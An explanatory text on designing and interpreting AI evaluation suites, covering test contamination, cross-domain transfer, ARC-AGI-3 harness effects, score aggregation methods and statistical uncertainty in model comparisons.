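A test suite can contain only a small part of the work users will give a model. To support a claim about the rest, the suite's builder has to include tasks that differ from what the model trained on and specify how they differ. Working out how to do an unfamiliar kind of task is much stronger evidence of adaptability than answering new questions in a familiar format.

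### A scale of distance from training

Suppose that a developer has tuned a model on thousands of published exam questions about contract law. An evaluator could test the model at five distances from that training:

| Distance | Example | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| New items of a known kind | Unpublished exam questions about contracts | The score does not depend on remembering particular items |
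| Altered versions of known items | A published question with one fact changed so that the answer is reversed | The model responds to the facts and not only to familiar wording |
| New type of task in a known domain | Drafting a contract from a client's emails | The model can use its knowledge in a form it has not practised |
| Domain withheld from tuning | Questions about medical records | The model's ability extends beyond law, though only a comparison with an untuned copy can show whether the tuning helped |
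| Environment with unknown rules | A game without instructions | The model can discover rules and goals by acting |

The order is approximate. A model that has memorised an item may do worse on an altered version than on a new item. A domain that the developer left out of tuning may still have appeared in the text the model was first trained on.

How unfamiliar the test tasks should be depends on the claim being tested. A hospital that wants a model to write summaries in a fixed format only needs to test it on new examples of that task. To test whether a model learns efficiently, in Chollet's sense of acquiring skills from little practice, evaluators need tasks that neither the model nor its developer has seen.

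### New and altered items

New items test whether a score depends on having seen the old ones. Suppose that Models A and B take 400 published items and 400 new ones written to the same instructions:

| | Published items | New items | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 78% | 12 |
| Model B | 80% | 79% | 1 |

If the new items were harder, both models should have lost marks. Model A lost 11 points more than Model B, and the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so Model A probably benefited from the published items. A drop shared by all models, such as the one on the rebuilt ImageNet test, is harder to interpret because the new items may just be more difficult.

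An altered item keeps most of the wording of a known one but changes something that affects the answer. In a question about a late delivery, the evaluator could move the deadline so that the delivery is on time. A model that still gives the old answer has probably relied on the wording. The evaluator should also make versions that change only irrelevant details, such as names, which should leave the answer the same. Somebody has to solve every new version afresh, since a small edit can make a question ambiguous or much harder.

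### Detecting contamination

Developers can look for leaked test items directly because they have the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It searched first for identical stretches of text, then for near-duplicates, and then for tasks with similar meaning.

A search for identical text misses paraphrased items, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out. Items can also reach a model indirectly, through a dataset derived from the benchmark. Looser matching can produce false matches. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) report that when they removed duplicates from a set of training problems, similarity measures tended to flag different problems that merely shared a template.

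Outsiders have to look for signs in the model's behaviour:

- The model reproduces a reference solution word for word, as several models did with repairs from SWE-bench Verified.
- It knows a convention that the prompt does not mention. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are puzzle tests in which the model infers how to transform a grid of coloured cells, with each colour coded as a number. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number although nobody had told it the code.
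- It agrees with a wrong answer key. Cheng and colleagues discarded training problems that a weak model "solved" more often than a strong one. The stored answers to such problems were often wrong, and the researchers suspected that the weak model had memorised them.

These signs indicate that a model has probably seen the material before, but not how much that raised its score. A model may also have memorised items without showing any of these signs.

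Models that can search the web may find answers during the test itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this on six medical benchmarks, mainly with Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and reads pages before answering. They checked its logs in three steps:

1. Compare the web addresses that each search returned with a list of dataset hosts, exam sites and benchmark names.
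2. Measure the longest stretch of text that a visited page shares with the question, as a fraction of the question's length.
3. Have a judge model decide whether the page gives away the answer.

On one benchmark, the judge model caught 83.3% of the answer leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms.

The worst case was MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, where the agent found leaked answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. Search raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%, but leaks probably explain only a small part of that gain. The agent got 97.5% right on most of the questions with leaked answers, compared with 84% to 90% on questions where the researchers found no leaked text. If the two groups were equally difficult, leaks raised accuracy by 7 to 13 points on about a quarter of the questions, which adds 2 or 3 points to the overall score. The researchers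 estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the highest figure on the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

An evaluator can prevent most of these leaks by giving the model an offline library instead of the open web. If the claim being tested requires live search, the evaluator should keep the full search logs and report the score without the affected questions.

### Training on the test task

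One model may be better prepared for a test than another even if neither has seen any of its items. For example, one developer may have trained its model on thousands of multiple-choice questions while the other concentrated on conversations. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, in a 2024 paper that Zhou and colleagues cite, call this training on the test task. It is not cheating, since practice at a useful kind of task may be what customers want. But it confounds comparisons, because more practice at the format can by itself make one family of models look more capable than another.

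They propose giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them. Suppose Model A scores 75% on a law exam and Model B scores 68%. The evaluator trains a copy of each model on the same 5,000 practice questions, none of them from the exam, and tests both copies. If Model A rises to 77% and Model B to 80%, the original lead came from preparation. If both rise by the same amount, Model A's lead probably didn't come from preparation for the format.

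For a firm that will use a model as sold, the ranking by original scores is more useful, because those scores include the effect of any preparation by the developer. If the firm plans to tune the model on its own cases, the ranking after equal training is more informative.

Evaluators also may not be able to use this method, because developers of commercial models often restrict outside training or do not offer it. They can instead put the same worked examples in every model's prompt, which takes fewer resources. This can teach a model how to present its answers, but it cannot match the effect of training on thousands of practice questions.

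### Training in one domain and testing in others

Cross-domain experiments test transfer directly by comparing a model trained in one domain with a copy that lacks that training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used two methods to train copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone. This open model had learned to predict text but had little practice in following instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, one copy learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, limited to those with correct final answers. In reinforcement learning, another copy wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was right.

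The table gives accuracy in per cent. The researchers made two supervised copies, and the one here imitated solutions with long written reasoning:

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
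| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Both methods greatly improved mathematics scores, but their effects on other tasks differed. Reinforcement learning raised every score in the table, although the gain in medicine was under 3 points. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores for programming and medicine and more than halved the average on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. Testing only mathematics would have missed these declines.

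The jump on ACPBench may partly reflect the model learning to give answers in a form that the grader accepts, since training on mathematics is unlikely to have made it six times as good at planning. Without ACPBench, the average over the other three reasoning tests rises from 36.6% to 46.2% after reinforcement learning but only to 37.5% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore still appears to transfer, but most of the apparent transfer from supervised fine-tuning came from ACPBench.

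Huan and colleagues also compute a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. Relative gains can mislead when the starting score is low. The other supervised copy, which imitated solutions without long reasoning, has an index of 741% for other reasoning tasks, even though its programming and medical scores fell. The index is so high because a rise from 10.7% to 69.3% on ACPBench counts as a gain of almost 550%. Anyone who reports transfer should publish the separate scores before and after training.

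The researchers also found this difference between the methods among more than 20 existing models. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried more of their mathematical gains over to other tasks, whatever their size or family. The existing models differed in other ways too, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence about the cause. The difference may arise because imitating another model's text changes a model more than reinforcement learning does. Supervised fine-tuning moved the model's choice of words much further from that of the original.

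Cheng and colleagues varied the training domain as well. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it). They used reinforcement learning to train the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, with a separate copy of each model for each domain, trained on 3,000 problems, and another copy trained on all 18,000.

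Models improved noticeably at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other domains, but they improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any training in reasoning could bring out those abilities. If so, gains in mathematics after training on logic are weak evidence that a model would also improve in a field that its earlier training barely covered.

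Transfer within these domains also depended on difficulty. Training on other domains clearly raised scores on easy tests such as HumanEval, but raised them much less on hard ones such as AIME 2024. In a separate experiment, compared with training on an unfiltered set of mathematics problems, training on a harder selection raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the HumanEval score from 82.3% to 73.1%. An evaluation with only hard tests could miss such a loss.

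The final Guru models, which were trained on the whole collection, show why a withheld domain is a useful check. Guru-7B averaged 43.3% over 17 tests, 8 points ahead of the best comparable open model. Fifteen of those tests came from the six domains it was trained on. On the other two, it trailed a rival called General Reasoner by about 1 point on LiveBench and 4 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The larger Guru-32B led its rivals clearly on LiveBench and by 0.2 points on IFEval. Training in six domains therefore gave the models more breadth, but the evidence of an advantage outside those domains is mixed.

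Neither study reported a separate score for law, and only Huan and colleagues reported one for medicine. Both studies used models far smaller than those at the frontier in late 2026. The results fit neither of Burnham's explanations neatly, since one shared ability should have improved logic and tables as well, while wholly separate abilities should not have improved together at all. This is a reason for anyone building a suite to test each domain that matters instead of inferring ability in it from mathematics scores.

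### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on turn-based games without giving them the rules or the goal. Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. At each turn the model can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, depending on the game. It has to find out what these actions do, infer what counts as winning and plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so knowledge of law or medicine doesn't help.

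The designers took several steps to keep the games unfamiliar. They made only 25 public. Another 55 are semi-private and used for testing commercial models, and 55 more are kept under tighter security for a competition. The hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If one existed, the games were probably too similar.

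The games also had to be solvable by people new to them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two of the ten completed every level the first time they played it.

The score measures how few actions the model needs. For each level that the model completes, the evaluator divides the number of actions a good human player took by the number the model took, caps the result at 1.15 and squares it. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. The score for a game cannot exceed the combined weight of the levels completed.

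Suppose that Model A matches the human player on the first three levels and then gets stuck, while Model B completes all five levels but uses twice as many actions:

- Model A: (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%
- Model B: (1/2)² = 25%

A score of 25% can therefore mean that a model solved everything slowly. A score of 100% is above the level of an average person. OpenAI estimated from the published records of human play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

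### The rise in scores and the gap between setups

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the four leading models on the official leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The best verified score was still only 1.5% on 30 June, according to Karten's *Continual Harness*. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, and The Decoder reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% in November, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

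The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI found in July that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out each game again at every move.

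| Model | Games | Standard harness | With preserved reasoning and compressed history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

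A harness can be better because people have built knowledge of the games into it. In an early test, researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, manages memory in a general way and worked on nearly all the hidden games, so GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that the model itself inferred their rules. The model scored 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes, which shows that this ability depends on working conditions.

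According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every user and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but finds this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost. A score obtained with adapted settings can support a claim about a product, but comparisons between models must use the same conditions. A widely repeated comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used different conditions. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

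The rise may have been so fast because models became much better at learning from their own actions, which should help with other unfamiliar work. Developers may also have prepared for this kind of game after seeing the format in March. Keeping the test items secret does not prevent this, because a developer can have a model invent thousands of similar tasks, keep those whose solutions a program can check, and train on them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it.

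*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. Entrants knew what kind of test they were building for, so a score around 70% does not require a model that is good at everything. Commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra do many other jobs well, so narrow specialisation is a less likely explanation for their scores, though they may still have had extra training for games.

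In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but considers the robustness of its ability the main unanswered question. A high score also became weaker evidence during the year. A model that scored 70% in March would have mastered a format new to its developer, but by November developers had had eight months to study it.

### When outsiders do not know the training data

Because companies rarely publish their training data, evaluators cannot certify a domain as unfamiliar. A test may look exotic to its author and still resemble thousands of exercises in a developer's private collection. Several partial remedies are available:

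- **Use items written after the training data ends.** This rules out memorising them, as long as the stated end date is accurate and the model cannot search the web. It does not rule out practice on the same kind of item.
- **Keep the task type secret until the test.** Someone with no connection to the developers can design a new type, run all the models on it at once and then publish it. Its first use is the most informative, because developers can prepare for the format afterwards.
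- **Invent the rules.** The insurer in the earlier example could write a fictional policy with its own definitions and deadlines. No model could recall it, although a model might have practised on similar policies.
- **Compare public and private scores.** ARC Prize tracks the gap between them as a sign of leaks. To interpret it, an evaluator needs to know which set is harder, and the foundation's own documents disagree. Its paper of March 2026 describes the public ARC-AGI-3 games as easier than the private ones, whereas its later testing policy describes them as harder.
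- **Ask the developer.** A company can disclose which task types it trained for and how it searched for overlap. Outsiders usually cannot verify the answer, but a public statement gives the company something to lose if it proves false.

Another approach is to supply the relevant experience during the test and measure how much the model improves. *GDPevo* (2026) does this with 24 groups of business tasks. Each group has five training tasks and five test tasks set in the same simulated business. The designers spread the business's rules across the training tasks and recombined them in the test tasks. Recombining the rules keeps a model from improving by copying a procedure demonstrated in training. The tasks still need to share rules, because failing to improve on unrelated tasks would not show that a model was unable to learn.

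The insurer could combine this with its fictional policy. It would test Models A and B on 200 invented claims, give each model five solved examples that illustrate different rules, and then test both on 200 more claims that combine those rules in new ways. If Model A's score rose from 60% to 64% and Model B's from 52% to 70%, Model B would be the better choice for a policy that changes every year, as long as staff can supply new examples each time.

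## Combining the scores and testing the ranking

A single number makes a suite easier to use, but it can hide the differences between domains that the builder set out to find. How much it hides depends on the averaging rule, the weights and the number of related tests in the suite. Suppose that Models A and B now get the following percentages, with 100 items in each domain:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Law | Medicine |
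|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 68 | 70 |
| A's lead | +20 | +10 | 0 | −18 | −10 |

### Three averaging rules

The arithmetic mean adds the five scores and divides by five. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root. The minimum is the lowest score.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Claim that it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70.0 | 69.6 | The model gets the most tasks right when each task belongs to one domain and all domains are equally common |
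| Geometric mean | 68.5 | 69.6 | The model is most likely to finish jobs that need every domain |
| Minimum | 50 | 68 | The model has no weak field |

Model A wins under the first rule and Model B under the other two, so the builder should choose the rule that fits the claim.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the arithmetic mean as an unspoken utilitarian principle. Only the total matters, so Model A's 20 extra points in mathematics make up for the 18 it lacks in law. That is reasonable for a user who gives the model all kinds of tasks and loses the same amount from each failure. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) objects that averaging favours well-rounded models too much, since some users want a model that does one thing very well. The score for their own domain is more useful to those users.

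The geometric mean makes sense for a job with one step from each domain. If the steps succeed independently, Model A finishes the job 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15.1% of the time and Model B 16.3%. The geometric mean ranks models in the same order as these probabilities. Equal proportional gains also raise it equally, so raising a law score from 50 to 55 helps as much as raising a programming score from 80 to 88. A single score of zero makes the mean zero, which is a problem if one test is so hard that good models fail every item.

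The minimum is sensitive to bad luck. Model B's scores are nearly equal, so whichever domain scores low by chance sets its minimum. If its true accuracies were those in the table, its minimum on a new test of the same size would average about 64. Model A's minimum would stay close to 50, because law would nearly always be its lowest score.

### Tasks that need two skills

The calculation for the five-step job assumes that skills succeed or fail independently. *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a single task needs two skills. Its benchmark, CrossEval, has 100 prompts for each of seven skills, such as reasoning, coding and image recognition, and 100 for each of seven pairs of skills. GPT-4o graded the answers of 17 models, using human-graded answers to the same prompts as a guide.

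In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two separate skills differed by more than 3 points. In 38 of these, its score on tasks that needed both skills was lower than either separate score. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, scored 56.8 for reasoning and 51.0 for image recognition, but 49.9 on the combined tasks. In the other 20 cases, the combined score fell between the two separate scores but closer to the lower one.

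The researchers then wrote instructions to strengthen one skill at a time. Instructions that raised Haiku's image recognition by 3.7 points raised its combined score by 4.6, even though its reasoning got slightly worse. Instructions that raised its reasoning by 2.9 points lowered its image recognition by 1.0 and its combined score by 3.5. In nine of the ten cases where one skill improved and the other declined, the combined score rose or fell with the weaker skill.

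Some of the combined tasks may have been harder, which would help explain why some scores fell below those for both individual skills. The Spanish reasoning prompts avoid this problem because they are translations of the English ones. Translation lowered the scores of 12 of the 17 models, but the median change was a drop of only 1.2 points. The models are also old, and the study did not test law or medicine as separate skills. The study is still a reason to doubt that Model A's strength in mathematics would help it with a medical negligence claim, which needs both law and medicine. Model A's lower score in those two subjects is 50, and Model B's is 68.

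### Weights and repeated domains

Many suites contain several mathematics benchmarks. Suppose that the builder includes three, that each model gets the same score on all of them, and that the headline is a plain mean over benchmarks:

- Model A: (3 × 90 + 80 + 70 + 50 + 60)/7 = 75.7
- Model B: (3 × 70 + 70 + 70 + 68 + 70)/7 = 69.7

Model A's lead has grown from 0.4 points to 6.0. The extra benchmarks confirm that it is better at mathematics, but they don't justify giving mathematics three times the weight of law.

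Much smaller changes in the weights can also reverse the ranking. If the other four domains share the remaining weight equally, Model A leads only when mathematics has more than 18.4% of the total, compared with 20% under equal weighting. Raising law's share from 20% to 22% would also put Model B ahead. The BenchHub experiments showed that rankings of real models also depend on the mix of domains.

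The builder can consider every possible set of weights instead of trying a few. If all sets are equally likely, Model A leads under 52% of them and Model B under 48%, which is close to a tie. If one model led under 95% of the sets, readers could weight the domains differently and still agree on the winner.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A mean of raw scores gives a point the same weight in every domain. Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that improvements may come more easily on some tasks than on others, in which case the mean rewards progress on the easy tasks more.

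The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by putting benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This logistic curve is S-shaped. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with abilities near 145, while WeirdML can distinguish models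 over a wider range.

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores. It can compare two models evaluated on different tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets a 90% credible interval, the range that contains its ability with 90% probability if the statistical model is right.

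The index gives each model a single ability score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model and say they chose it for simplicity. They also show how to look for what it misses by comparing each actual benchmark score with the one the curve predicts. In line with Burnham's second component, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

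A single ability estimate can hide large differences between domains, as Models A and B show. Suppose that every domain's benchmarks have a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. If the builder fits one ability to each model by minimising the squared errors, as in the original version of the index, Model A gets 148.5 and Model B gets 148.3. Estimating ability separately in each domain gives Model A scores from 140 in law to 162 in mathematics, while Model B's scores stay between 147.5 and 148.5.

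Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and its *Domain-specific ECI* explains the method. For mathematics and software engineering, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability from the benchmarks in that domain. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI first adds 34 of them and fits everything again. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index is as good at mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. The separate scores cannot show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because the method scales every domain's scores to rise at the same overall pace.

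### Controlling for repeated benchmarks

The curves correct for difficulty but not for repetition. In the invented example, counting mathematics three times would increase Model A's lead on the ability scale from 0.2 to 3.0 points. The builder could keep only one mathematics benchmark, but would then lose the information in the other two.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, propose keeping all the benchmarks and giving less weight to those that resemble many others. Their method, also called Balance of Benchmarks, works as follows:

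1. Fit a curve for each benchmark, much as the Epoch index does.
2. Use a language model to turn each benchmark's description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together.
3. Calculate how crowded the neighbourhood of each benchmark is. Its density is ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2h²), where dᵢⱼ is the distance between descriptions i and j, and h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar.
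4. Give each benchmark a weight proportional to 1/ρᵢ when estimating the models' abilities.

A benchmark that has no similarity to any other has a density of 1, because the sum includes the benchmark itself. Three identical listings of a mathematics test have a density of 3 each, so each gets a third of the normal weight and together they count as one test. With three such listings, the weighted means for Models A and B would return to 70.0 and 69.6. Three different mathematics tests with a similarity of 0.5 between each pair would have a density of 2 each and together count as 1.5 tests. Model A would then average 71.8 and Model B 69.6.

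Lin and Lin tested the method on scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks in turn, they added four exact copies to the list and measured how many places models moved in the ranking. The average model moved 0.63 places with the density weights, 1.95 with equal weights and the same kind of curves, and 5.9 with a plain average of standardised scores. Even with the density weights, the worst-affected model moved 44 places.

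The advantage disappeared when few models had scores on the copies. If a benchmark and its four copies each get a fifth of the weight, the result of a model with a score only on the original counts for a fifth of what it should. When the copies covered only 25% of the models that had the original score, the density weights moved models by 0.76 places, compared with 0.68 for equal weights. Lin and Lin reduced the displacement to 0.15 places by calculating the density separately for each model, using only the benchmarks on which it had scores. This version is the better choice for combining published scores, because developers seldom report the same tests.

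The density weights made the ranking more stable, but there is no clear evidence that they made it more accurate, since they predicted how models would rank on withheld benchmarks about as well as equal weights did. Expanding the suite from ten selected benchmarks to the full collection raised the average correlation with withheld rankings from 0.80 to 0.84. Two tests with similar descriptions may measure different abilities, so a builder should compare the weights with the correlations between models' scores.

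### Three checks on a lead

Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, offers three quick checks on a claim that one model is better than another. They need only the domain scores. Oh calls a lead fragile if it fails any of them:

| Check | What it measures | Fails at | Model A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | The average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps across domains | 0.2 or less | 0.4/15.2 = 0.03 |
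| Win rate | The share of domains in which the leader is ahead | 60% or less | 2/5 = 40% |
| Breakdown point | The smallest share of domains whose removal ends the lead | 20% or less | 1/5 = 20% |

Model A fails all three. Without mathematics it would average 65.0 and Model B 69.5, and removing programming would also put Model B ahead.

The effect size here mainly measures how consistent a model's lead is across domains. A model that led by one or two points in every domain would have a large effect size, although few users would notice the difference. With five domains, the breakdown check tests whether any single domain decides the result.

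Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models (the top 14 on the two time-series leaderboards). The share of fragile leads ranged from 39% to 75% and averaged 54%. Only two of the leaderboards are pure language-model tests, and their rates were among the lowest, at 39% on HELM's version of MMLU and 44% on LiveBench. The highest rates came from time-series forecasting, so the overall average is a poor guide to how fragile leads are among language models.

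On MMLU, fragile leads were most common among the top ten models, where claims to be the best usually arise. Using all 57 subjects instead of seven did not make fragile leads less common. More subjects of the same kind give a better estimate of the average gap, but they do not make models' strengths more alike. A fragile lead can still be real, since being much better in a few domains may raise a model's average, but "better on average" would describe it more fairly than "better across the board".

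### Two kinds of uncertainty

The 0.4-point gap between Models A and B is uncertain because the suite contains only some of the possible questions in each domain, and only some domains. A claim about these five domains has to allow for the choice of questions, and a claim about fields in general also has to allow for the choice of domains.

With 100 independent items per domain, a score of p has a variance of p(1 − p)/100. Adding the variances of all ten scores, dividing by 25 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the difference between the two averages. The 95% interval for Model A's lead therefore runs from about −5 to +6 points. Model B could easily come out ahead on another set of questions from the same domains.

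Comparing the models item by item makes the estimate more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the models' results on individual items. The correlation is usually positive. Models A and B have standard errors of 1.9 and 2.1 points, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error of the gap from 2.8 points to 2.0.

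Running each model several times also makes its score more precise. Two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models (*evalci*, 2026). In Miller's example, where the probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, answering every item twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

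The true uncertainty can be much larger when questions are grouped. If 100 law questions concern only ten cases, a model that misreads one case may get ten answers wrong. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when he treated every question as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

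Builders who shorten tests to save money soon can't tell similar models apart. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) checked how often a small selection of items ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark. When the models were 3.5 points apart, every method of selecting ten questions from MMLU-Pro agreed with the full test less than 80% of the time. Ranking models with fairly similar scores often required as many as 250 questions, and at that size random selection did about as well as more elaborate methods.

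We can estimate the uncertainty about domains by treating the five as a random sample of all the fields the builder might have included. The gaps of +20, +10, 0, −18 and −10 have a standard deviation of 15.2 points, so their average has a standard error of 15.2/√5, or 6.8 points. With so few domains, the 95% interval runs from about −18 to +19. This interval already includes the uncertainty about items. Even with unlimited items in each domain, the standard error would only fall to about 6.2 points, so longer tests would barely help. If the gaps varied as much in other fields, the suite would need about 36 domains for a 5-point lead to be statistically significant.

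Builders favour fields that have good benchmarks rather than drawing domains at random, and developers prepare their models for the same fields. The 6.8 points are therefore a rough guide, and probably too low if models differ more in untested fields.

The insurer in the earlier example can ignore this second uncertainty because it knows which work the model will do. Weighted by the insurer's shares of 45% medicine, 35% law, 15% mathematics and 5% programming, Model A scores 62.0% and Model B 69.3%. Model B's lead of 7.3 points has a standard error of 4.0 points. Comparing the models item by item, with a correlation of 0.5, reduces the standard error to about 2.8 points, which makes the lead statistically significant. The test results therefore support choosing Model B for the insurer's work, but they don't establish which model is more capable in general.

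### Diversity and stability

Dehghani and colleagues coined the term "benchmark lottery" in 2021 for how success can depend on which tasks a field happens to adopt. They took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE and recalculated the ranking for every selection of tasks. The 70 selections of four tasks produced six different winners. Models A and B show the same effect on a small scale. Of the ten ways to choose three of their five domains, Model A wins five, Model B wins four and one is a tie, so anyone who chooses the domains after seeing the scores can also choose the winner.

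Zhang and Hardt later measured how this instability relates to a suite's diversity. They defined diversity as how much the model rankings differ between tasks, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for no agreement. They defined sensitivity as the largest share of model pairs that can swap places in the overall ranking after changes that should not matter.

For suites that average scores, the change was to replace some correct answers in the answer key with random ones. On average, this brings models' scores closer together without changing their order on the task. Suppose the mathematics test has four options per question and half of its key becomes random. Model A's expected mathematics score falls from 90% to 57.5% and Model B's from 70% to 47.5%. Model A is still better at mathematics, but Model B now leads overall by 65.1% to 63.5%, because the smaller gap in mathematics no longer outweighs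 the gaps in law and medicine.

Across the suites that average scores, diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96. GLUE, whose tasks are fairly similar, had a diversity of 0.16, and at most 11% of its model pairs changed order. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and at most 54% of its pairs changed order. These are worst cases, since the researchers searched for the most damaging combination of changes and allowed almost all of a task's answers to become random, which is nearly the same as removing the task. When at least half of the answers had to stay correct, 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still change order.

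Part of this trade-off is mathematically unavoidable. If every task ranks the models identically, no set of positive weights can change the overall order. In a diverse suite, where tasks rank the models differently, changing the weights can favour a different model.

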